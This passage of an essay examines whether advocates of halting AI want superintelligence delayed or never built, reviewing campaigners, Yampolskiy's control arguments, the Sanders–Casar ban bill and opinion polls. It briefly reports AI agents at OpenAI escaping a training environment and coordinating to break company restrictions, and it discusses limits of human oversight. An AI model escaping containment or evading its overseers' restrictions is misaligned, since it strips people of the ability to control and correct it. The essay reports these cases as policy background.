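Such hopes explain much less outside that circle. Da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI's ultimate goal as preventing catastrophe, and call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal". They would drop it if they found a better way to prevent catastrophe. People can share that goal without looking forward to superintelligence. A PauseAI volunteer can accept that proof of safety would remove the objection to building it, and still not care whether anyone does.

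### Blaming the method

Advocates can also speak of delay because they object to current methods of building superintelligence, not necessarily to superintelligence itself. The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that superintelligence would kill everyone if people built it with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding. Scher and colleagues likewise blame deep learning, the automated training behind modern AI. MIRI says a halt would keep laboratories from building superintelligence "without knowing how to steer it".

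A halt based on a warning about present methods could end if better ones are found, so "delay" is accurate whatever the person giving the warning hopes for. This explanation fits more of the proposals than transhumanism does. PauseAI's demand for proof and the 2025 Statement's requirement of scientific consensus both concern how people build superintelligence. It also fits Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, who signed the Statement and spoke of what researchers must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). But it explains only why a halt could end. Explaining why someone would regret a permanent halt requires a view about what superintelligence is worth.

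Scher and colleagues would also extend their restrictions beyond deep learning to other kinds of AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, so a developer could not escape the halt by inventing a new technique. Researchers would still have to learn how to align the systems it produced. If one method after another had the same problem, a halt meant to address particular methods would become permanent in practice, although nobody had decided that it should.

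### Doubt that anyone can abstain forever

Other advocates ask for a delay because they don't think they can get anything longer. Axios' *First look* reported the AI Futures Project's view that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. *AI 2040* includes a complete and permanent halt, called Plan S, as an alternative. *A short summary of AI 2040* gives two reasons for not preferring it. The first is that the halt would almost certainly collapse within years or decades and the race would then resume, perhaps in worse political conditions. The second is that the longer the halt lasted, the more likely someone would be to build superintelligence in secret. The project would therefore use a period of cooperation to make as much progress on alignment as possible.

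This is a forecast about politics, and Kokotajlo holds it tentatively. He told a critic that Plan S was "a serious proposal" and "might even be better than Plan A". Still, the project's authors seem to see superintelligence as more than something they have to accept. When a reader asked why people in the last part of the scenario don't let their AI systems settle the great questions of philosophy, one of the authors replied that by that stage "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs".

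The same forecast explains little about Yudkowsky and Soares. In 2000 Yudkowsky believed that no intelligent species could stay at the same level forever. But in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* he and Soares argue that governments that understood the danger would keep a ban, because breaking it would be suicide, and that those governments could threaten or use force against one that did not understand. Yudkowsky and Soares still want superintelligence someday.

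Supporters of a halt can expect it to last and still want superintelligence eventually. In a comment on the *AI 2040* announcement, one reader proposed that governments destroy a large share of the world's AI chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines those factories depend on. Rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years even if the agreement failed. The reader thought the race would probably not restart for a very long time, and defended the plan by arguing that an attempt to build AGI in a hundred years would likely go better than one now.

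### Persuading people who like technology

Calling a halt a delay also makes it easier to defend to people who distrust anyone opposed to progress. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities* that they want to address "fellow technophiles" who have learned to be wary of technophobia. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and argued that people who want the growth and abundance need to avoid the risks. PauseAI called for "a pause" in the October 2024 version of its proposal and a "temporary pause" in the February 2025 version. The condition for ending the pause had not changed, so the new word mainly reassured readers.

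Russell's remark that the 2025 Statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" also made it sound milder. He called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which was what he wanted from it. Other signatories wanted something else. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary". The Statement's two conditions let all of them sign the same text. That text leaves open whether its signatories want superintelligence later or never, so it is not evidence of either view.

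If advocates spoke of a better future only to persuade, they would presumably say less about it to people who would rather not have superintelligence at all. There is some evidence that they do. In *Time*, Yudkowsky recalled hearing that people outside the industry often react to the danger by saying "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He welcomed this as saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years, and did not add that AGI would be worth having later. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* has a final phase about flourishing, but *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a later ControlAI campaign that anyone can join, aims to "prevent the development of artificial superintelligence" and gives no date. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Aligned to whom?* that countries can agree on a ban without agreeing about whether humanity should ever build superintelligence.

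This shows that advocates emphasise different things to different audiences, but not that they invented their hopes. Yudkowsky and Soares could leave their hopes out, and a mass campaign might do better without them, since surveys find most Americans wary of superintelligence. They still publish these hopes, mostly in answers to questions that readers have to look for.

OpenAI's words deserve more suspicion, because the company profits from building AI and would benefit from rules that also bound its competitors. Altman and Brockman promise never to build superintelligence if it would mean giving up human control. That promise requires no sacrifice from them unless someone else can decide when too much control would be lost, and they have not said who would. OpenAI also says that in September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training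 environment, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. That pause is better evidence than the promise that OpenAI is willing to stop.

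## Who says superintelligence should never be built, and why?

Some people reject superintelligence without naming any condition that would change their minds. A few reject it because they think nobody could ever be sure of controlling it, and others because they think no company has the right to build it on everyone else's behalf. Some would object even to a perfectly obedient superintelligence, because it would leave people too little to do.

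### No proof that lasts forever

Stop AI holds to its argument that no experiment can show AGI will stay safe forever, even if AGI could cure cancer. In its written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to:

- destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, beginning with any that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train;
- disband the companies and divisions that build such models, and track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons;
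- ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video entirely;
- create a federal agency whose members must believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

Stop AI's demand about the agency would make the ban very hard to reconsider. If a researcher found a way to control superintelligence, the officials judging the work would have been hired because they believe this is impossible. Stop AI says anyone who believed otherwise would fail to do what a permanent ban requires.

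Stop AI also expects better algorithms to let developers do more with less computation, so it would lower the limit to 10¹² operations and phase out anything above it. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per example, so a network with only a million weights would exceed this limit after about 170,000 examples. Stop AI compares the limit to IBM's Watson, which ran at 80 trillion operations a second, so it seems to have confused a total number of operations with a computer's speed. Taken literally, the limit would outlaw much ordinary software. Stop AI accepts that phasing systems out too quickly could cause infrastructure to collapse, but considers that better than extinction.

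Stop AI still wanted a permanent ban in July 2025, when it announced a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco office (Stop AI, 2025). In its press release, the group repeated the argument about experiments and demanded that OpenAI shut down. It didn't mention the computing limits or the ban on AI-generated content, but their omission from a short press release is weak evidence that the group had dropped them.

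Stop AI puts the burden of proving "absolute safety" on developers because extinction is irreversible. Its argument needs this premise to explain why superintelligence is different, since nobody can show by experiment that anything will stay safe forever. The premise has some force, because even a tiny yearly chance of a superintelligence turning on people would add up over thousands of years. But any constant danger adds up in the same way, including the danger of an engineered plague in a world that has given up superintelligence. Neither world can be absolutely safe, so people would have to compare the two risks, and Stop AI's argument provides no way to do that.

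### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a stronger claim. Stop AI says that nobody could know whether a superintelligence would stay safe, while Yampolskiy argues that nobody could fully control one in the first place. He set out the case in a 2022 paper in the *Journal of Cyber Security and Mobility*, drawing on several limits that he had described separately:

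1. People can't predict every decision of a mind much smarter than they are. If they could, they could make those decisions themselves.
2. They can't fully understand its reasons either. A complete explanation would be too complicated for them, and a simplified one would leave things out.
3. They can't be certain that it is safe by checking it, because the person or program doing the checking may also make mistakes, and so may whoever checks the checker.

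Yampolskiy also thinks people face a choice between control and safety. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car under direct control brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway. A cleverer car waits until it can pull over safely, and a still cleverer one guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest area. The cleverest stops at a gym without being asked, because exercise would do the passenger good. With each step, the passenger gets a safer and more considerate ride but has less control over it.

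He adds a logical puzzle about direct control. A machine ordered to disobey can't comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. So no machine can obey every possible order, but neither can a human employee, and employers don't usually conclude that they have no control over their staff.

The limits on prediction and checking are more serious, but they also fall short of proving Yampolskiy's case. A spectator can confidently predict that a chess program will beat a human champion without being able to predict any of its moves. This is possible because the program's goal is known, whereas the goals of today's AI are not. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but engineers still prove things about particular programs that they have designed to be easy to check. In a 2023 paper, Max Tegmark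 and Steve Omohundro proposed building advanced AI this way, with mathematical proofs that it meets safety requirements, though nobody has done so for anything as complicated as a modern language model.

Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* recounts an exchange between the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt and Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. Leike said that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough", and that the standard would depend on how the technology developed. Hunt thought this was inadequate because a superintelligence would find and exploit any gap in its safeguards.

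Yampolskiy sees some value in safety research. He told Hunt that it might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt guessed at an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. They agree that control can never be certain, but their estimates differ by a factor of ten billion, so the estimates can't come from the impossibility argument. That argument is compatible with a 1% chance of success and with a 99% chance. The case for never building superintelligence depends on the chance staying low, and progress in alignment could raise it.

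### The ban before Congress

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the introduced bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, whereas their earlier summary included AI that only matches people. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general intelligence.

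The bill's temporary pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stop AI would destroy systems above the same threshold, but Sanders and Casar would let work on them resume under the new regulator, a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

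A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", a common name for forced dissolution. They compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

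The sponsors give two reasons for the ban. The first is loss of control. A press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, a breach that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. The second reason is political. Sanders said that people in America and throughout the world should decide the future of humanity, not a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs."

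Evidence that a superintelligence could be controlled would answer the first reason but not the second, because one that did exactly what its owner wanted might still be the most anti-democratic technology ever built if the owner were one company. Sanders's political objection doesn't rule out superintelligence forever either, because it concerns who decides. It would no longer apply if voters around the world chose to build a superintelligence and could still govern it afterwards.

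Sanders's own description of the ban also leaves doubt about how much he wants to forbid. In a post quoted by Axios, he described superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". A superintelligence that people could control would not fit that description, although it would fit the bill's definition. In March 2026, a draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) to stop the construction of new AI data centres approvingly cited the Future of Life Institute's conditional prohibition, including the words "not lifted before", but the condition was gone by September.

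Some of the ban's supporters seem to have a condition in mind as well. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, endorsed the bill because he thought the current path would most likely end in existential catastrophe. He said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Both were backing a law with no end date to get through a dangerous period, and neither was objecting to a superintelligence that went right.

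Casar has since used conditional language too. In an interview released on 11 November, he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He wanted to restrain it "until we have better control on the situation", and thought some Republicans might agree. Such a narrow law could pass sooner than the full bill and would be easier to repeal.

On 2 December, Sanders called AI a national emergency in a speech on the Senate floor and again asked for both the pause and the ban. He conceded that the experts' fears might be wrong and that AI might develop safely "for the betterment of humanity", but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). This argument from caution supports a long conditional halt at least as well as a permanent ban. The bill had not advanced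 since going to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Sanders plans to bring it back in January, according to Gioino (2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

### Objections to the bill

The bill's permanent prohibitions would apply well before anyone built a superintelligence. It bans systems with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. By the sponsors' account, the leading laboratories already have systems that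 the bill would outlaw. The bill would make it illegal to build, possess or fund such a system, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

The sponsors may have intended some of this. Their new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they evidently expected it to find some. But Casar also said he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, and a system good enough at science to produce them may well be good enough to speed up AI research. If developers couldn't remove the ability to do AI research without losing the ability to do medical research, the bill would deprive patients of some medical advances even if nobody was close to superintelligence.

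Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, supports a federal AI agency and might support a pause of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the bill, arguing that its permanent, unilateral ban on superhuman AI research is too broad and would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He also thinks the sponsors underestimate how hard it is to measure whether an AI exceeds human ability, and that they focus too much on hypothetical dangers and too little on current ones.

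The American ban would not depend on agreements with other countries, but the bill directs the government to seek them, so the charge that the ban is unilateral is only partly fair. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere objected to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to set its own rules according to how much risk it is willing to take. That is a good reason to regulate, but it doesn't address what the United States should do if China continues.

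Marcus objects mainly that only another act of Congress could undo the ban. He would rather give companies a high standard to meet, which would also encourage research on meeting it. Under a conditional law, experts at an agency could allow superintelligence after reviewing a developer's evidence, while under the Sanders–Casar bill, elected representatives would have to vote for it. People who support the ban for the sake of self-government might prefer to require that vote.

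### Aguirre's closed gates

Marcus took his preferred wording from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who cofounded the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* sounds like a permanent refusal. In the subtitle, he promises to explain "why and how we should close the gates to AGI and superintelligence", and what people should build instead. He uses "AGI" to mean a system that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would allow systems that lack at least one of these, and would cap the computation developers could use to train and run AI.

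The September 2026 text that Marcus quotes would let developers build systems with more of the combination "only if and when" they showed an independent authority, with high assurance, that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Aguirre therefore supports a conditional prohibition rather than a permanent ban, as do the signatories of his Institute's 2025 Statement.

Aguirre's condition may still be harder to meet than it looks. In *Control Inversion*, also from 2025, he argues that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". A chief executive whose staff did a year's work every day could not follow the business or make most of its decisions, even if the staff were completely loyal and reported everything. If oversight means that people understand and direct what happens, alignment alone would not provide it. Aguirre would accept a superintelligence that met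 his condition, but a machine far beyond human understanding might never meet it.

### What would be left for people to do

Joseph Weizenbaum objected to giving machines certain human roles long before anyone had to worry about controlling them. In the 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed when users confided in it and some psychiatrists suggested automating therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that there are "certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not they could do them. These included judging court cases and work that depends on respect, understanding and love between people, such as therapy. He thought a computer should not decide how a person's life should go, because it has not lived a human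 life.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly. He had asked what a judge knows that people couldn't tell a computer, and he thought Weizenbaum's moralising was vague enough to invite authoritarian abuse. He had a point about vagueness, because Weizenbaum gave examples of forbidden tasks but no reliable test for recognising others. But Weizenbaum's objection doesn't depend on machines making mistakes, and he would have refused even a perfectly safe artificial judge. He gave much less reason to refuse a superintelligence that only designed drugs or proved theorems, so his view would support limits on how people use superintelligence more than a ban on building it.

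In his comment on the 2025 Statement, Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and argued that controllable AI tools could deliver the benefits more safely. This objection is easier to answer with evidence. If he is right, even a small risk is not worth taking, but the argument would fail if some great benefit required superintelligence. He also warned that superintelligence would probably break the "operating system of human civilization". He has used that phrase before for language, which people use to create laws, money and religions. If machines came to create most of those, people would be living in a culture they had not made, even if the machines were benign. Harari didn't say whether he would therefore reject a safe system.

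Religious statements are often more permissive than their language suggests. In *Antiqua et Nova*, published in January 2025, two Vatican departments described human intelligence as tied to the body, relationships and openness to God. They warned that substituting something man-made for God would be idolatry. But they welcomed many uses of AI and didn't call for a permanent ban on superintelligence. In an open letter that May, the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez asked for powerful AI tools to cure diseases, and opposed autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Their wording leaves open whether they would accept such machines if someone learned to control them.

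A 2019 statement from the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention goes further, denying that people should ever use technology to "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted to humanity alone. A superintelligence that ran the world would presumably usurp that dominion, even if it ruled kindly and competently. People who hold this view could accept a very capable machine as a tool but not as a ruler, even with proof of its good intentions.

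The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a convert to Orthodox Christianity, is the clearest example of someone who would reject even a safe superintelligence. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he treats AI as the latest product of a centuries-long effort to replace nature, tradition and God with human control. A superintelligence that worked perfectly would complete that effort, so he would consider success worse than failure. Like Kass and McKibben before him, he worries about how people change when they get what they want. He is less concerned with legislation than with how people live, and recommends self-denial, from strict limits on technology to giving it up as far as possible.

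One reply to all these views is that people can keep doing things after machines surpass them, as with chess, which has become more popular since computers overtook the best players. But people play chess for its own sake, while much of the satisfaction in medicine or science comes from being needed. A doctor might not be satisfied diagnosing patients as a hobby after a machine had already done it better. Stop AI similarly says that people who enjoyed their work would lose purpose in life. This objection is separate from its argument about extinction and would still apply if superintelligence were proven safe.

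Unlike enhancement, superintelligence also can't be left to individual choice, which helps the critics. Bostrom answered the bioconservatives by saying that individuals should be free to enhance themselves or not. But nobody can opt out of living in a world that contains a superintelligence the way they can turn down a drug, so either the people who want it or the people who don't will have to live with the other group's decision. That gives Kingsnorth a legitimate claim to be heard, but not a veto, because a permanent ban would impose his choice on people who might be hoping for a cure.

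### More minds, more suffering

A small group of ethicists dreads the enormous future that Bostrom calculated. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that settling space would probably increase total suffering. Settlers might, for example, spread wild animals to other planets or run huge numbers of simulations containing minds that can feel pain. Bostrom's larger estimate allowed for 10³⁸ minds at one time. If only one in a billion were in agony, that would be 10²⁹ minds, about ten billion billion times the number of people now alive. Someone who thinks happy lives cannot make up for lives of torment may prefer that nobody ever settles space, and superintelligence is the most likely means of settling it.

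Most people would reject the premise, since they accept some suffering in their own lives for the sake of the good things. Even those who accept the premise have mostly not campaigned for a permanent ban. Tomasik was unsure whether a human-controlled AI would cause more suffering than an uncontrolled one, and a superintelligence might also be able to prevent suffering that people can't. Lukas Gloor, another researcher in this group, instead proposed "fail-safe" measures, which involve designing AI so that it would not create vast suffering even if alignment failed.

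A proof of safety would not reassure these writers as it would Yampolskiy or Scholz, because it would show only that a superintelligence would do what its makers wanted. These writers are partly afraid of what the makers would want. If the makers wanted to fill the galaxy with life and gave little thought to its quality, an obedient machine could cause more suffering than one that never worked.

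## Does the public want it later or never?

Few writers or campaigners would refuse a safe superintelligence, but many people choose "never" when a poll offers it as an answer. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, 30% of American adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The Institute published the results alongside its 2025 Statement and gave more prominence to the 64% who opposed development either altogether or until it is proven safe.

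### A poll that offered both answers

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a survey panel. It reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of mental tasks, and "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all of them. These are close to the usual meanings of AGI and superintelligence. The firm then asked how developers should proceed with each, offering "never" and "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe" as separate answers.

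| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 40% | 34% |
| Classed by the pollster as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

Nearly half of the people who opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions wanted it never built. Superhuman AI drew more opposition than expert-level AI because more people chose "never". Support for that answer was 13 points higher, while support for waiting until the technology was safe was six points lower.

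The 64% majority against building superhuman AI now includes both the people who said "never" and the 34% who would wait for proof. That 34% can also be added to the 16% who would let developers go ahead, which makes 50% who would accept superhuman AI on some terms, not counting anyone whose answer was ambiguous. A campaigner for a permanent ban and someone who hopes for superintelligence eventually can therefore both find support in the same poll.

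Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported the 30% and the 34% separately, and disclosed that the Future of Life Institute donates to its publisher. The Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also said that the 64% included people who wanted superintelligence never built. But Hardin's press release described all 64% as wanting no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This counted people who never wanted it built as people waiting for proof, and made the public look closer to the Institute's Statement than it was.

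The same press release quoted the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% includes everyone except the 5% who wanted it developed as quickly as possible, so it also includes about 11% who were content with normal business processes, as well as people who gave no clear opinion.

### What people might mean by "never"

Some of the 30% may agree with Stop AI that nobody could ever prove superintelligence safe. Others may share Kingsnorth's view that it would be bad even if it worked perfectly. Bryson Gillette put both in the same category. A pollster could separate them by asking everyone who answered "never" whether superintelligence should be built if it were shown to be safe.

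The reasons respondents endorsed suggest that proof of safety would not persuade some of them. Of all the adults polled, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Almost as many said the same of machines replacing human decision-making (65%), power concentrating in whoever creates the technology (65%), and a transformation of human society and values (61%). An AI that reliably obeyed its makers could still cause the last three. But respondents rated each reason separately, so their answers don't show which one would decide the matter for them.

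Many respondents also liked what transhumanists hope for. Fifty-eight percent called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 22% called it a bad one. Only 8% had called curing diseases a bad reason to develop expert-level AI. The comparison is rough because the two questions concerned different technologies, but it suggests that some respondents, like Kass, welcome medicine but distrust the conquest of death.

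People who said superhuman AI should never be built did not necessarily expect that outcome. While 30% of adults wanted it never built, only 23% thought that governments or technical obstacles would prevent it, and 67% thought somebody would develop it.

These opinions may not be firm. Among the people who opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, 55% said they had no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding of it. They had read a description that included both the "enormous benefits" claimed by proponents and the "extreme risks" claimed by critics. They also read that many researchers thought expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, which may have made waiting for proof sound less practical.

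In the poll, 72% of people who scored high on a test of knowledge about current AI abilities opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored low. This is weaker evidence than it looks that learning about AI makes people cautious, because the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. People who followed news about AI's dangers were therefore likely to score well.

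### Asking only about "until"

Some later polls have asked about a conditional halt without offering a permanent one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026 about a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. In the toplines, 45% agreed strongly, 24% agreed somewhat, 24% were unsure and 9% disagreed.

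Someone who never wants superintelligence could consistently agree, as with the Institute's Statement. The total of 69% is close to the 64% who had chosen either "never" or "only after confirming" four months earlier. We would expect this if most people who wanted a permanent ban accepted the conditional one when offered nothing stronger, but the two samples differ too much to establish it. Voters had also just read six pairs of statements contrasting human control and accountability with faster, less regulated development, which may have encouraged them to agree.

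In a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, tested how support for a ban depends on the alternative (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The proposed ban would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

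Support for a ban fell by 42 points when the pollster offered voters an option between a ban and nothing. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each cite a real majority from these results. The AI Policy Institute calls this proposal "an outright ban" in its charts, though it explains in the text that the ban was explicitly temporary. A reader who saw only the charts might conclude that voters had rejected a permanent ban, but the pollster didn't ask about one.

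In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. Voters could agree with this and still prefer the standards to the ban without contradicting themselves, because the ban would have stopped every system more powerful than today's, including many short of superintelligence, while the standards required guardrails to stop AI from evading human control.

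Both surveys used web panels, and the AI Policy Institute says anyone could join the ones it used. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, left such surveys out of a comparison of American attitudes because they can be badly biased. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3% did. Careless answers like these would distort an 82% to 8% result less than an estimate of how many people belong to the small group who want a permanent ban. Weighting the sample by age or education doesn't remove them, and the published margins of error don't account for them.

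### Opposition with no time attached

Other polls measure whether people oppose superintelligence, but not for how long. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted at the end of September 2026. It found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% believed that people would keep little or no control over it.

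The 64% and 58% results are not directly comparable, so they don't show that opposition fell over the year. The earlier sample included adults who were not registered to vote, and its respondents chose among several policies. The 2026 result also concerns companies, and a voter who objects to a private company owning a superintelligence might accept one under public control, even without further proof of safety.

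Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported still higher support for the Sanders–Casar bill. Because the figure covers the whole bill, it doesn't show how many voters want its ban on superintelligence to be permanent. Some may have wanted only its temporary pause and accepted the rest to get it.

British polling also leaves unclear whether people want superintelligence later or never. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing the development of smarter-than-human AI, but they could want that law today and still expect a later government to repeal it.

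Reporters sometimes add a "never" that the survey question left out. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* covered an earlier survey in which 63% agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, while 16% disagreed. The article introduced this as a question about "delaying" superintelligence, but the headline was about preventing it from "ever being achieved". Depending on how far they read, readers could conclude that nearly two-thirds of Americans wanted either a permanent ban or a delay.

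Fewer people want to end the development of AI in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is consistent with the 30% who said "never" to superhuman AI, because a person can want better medical software but not superintelligence.

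The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) contains the closest thing to a question about refusal on principle. In July, 49.5% of American adults disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have that power. At most about half can have agreed with each statement, and fewer if anyone was neutral. Both statements concerned AI in general, which most people already use or know about. More people might object in principle to a machine that surpassed them at everything, but these results can't show how many.

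### Speed and worry

The best general surveys, which recruit people at random, show that Americans are uneasy about AI, but they don't include a question about whether anyone should eventually build superintelligence. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. In interviews between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

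This 64% is unrelated to the Future of Life Institute's 64%. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want superintelligence in 2040, in 2140 or never. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same share for February, 63%, while 2% said "too slowly" and 16% were unsure. But *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

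Wording can produce differences at least this large. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares two results from 2023. When people could say that AI development was too fast, fine or too slow, 49% said too fast and 30% said fine. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether people preferred to slow development down or speed it up, 72% preferred to slow it down. Evidently, some people who think the current pace is fine would choose a slower one if asked.

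Roser compared five surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive views in every one. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June, and 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. An advocate could cite Pew's 9% to argue that almost nobody likes AI, or Quinnipiac's 34% to argue that a third of the country does.

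Fear of extinction doesn't show whether people want superintelligence later or never, either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very and 35% somewhat, in Roser's breakdown). In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People who want standards may expect AI development to continue under them, or may see them as the most they can get.

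Describing one option favourably can also produce a large majority. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a December 2025 Fox News poll in which about 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI that managed the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Few people object to being careful. Both options also assumed that development would continue, so a voter who wanted it to end had to choose the careful approach or give no answer.

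### What AI researchers prefer

AI researchers are less inclined than the public to want a slowdown. The 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite for its estimates of extinction risk also asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the existing pace, and 38% a faster one. People who have made a career of improving AI may be more hopeful about it than others.

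The question covered only five years, so the answers don't show whether the researchers would ever want superintelligence. A researcher could want slower progress and still hope for a safer superintelligence in 2050, or want faster progress on better medical tools and no superintelligence at all.

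## How is the cost of delay counted in lives?

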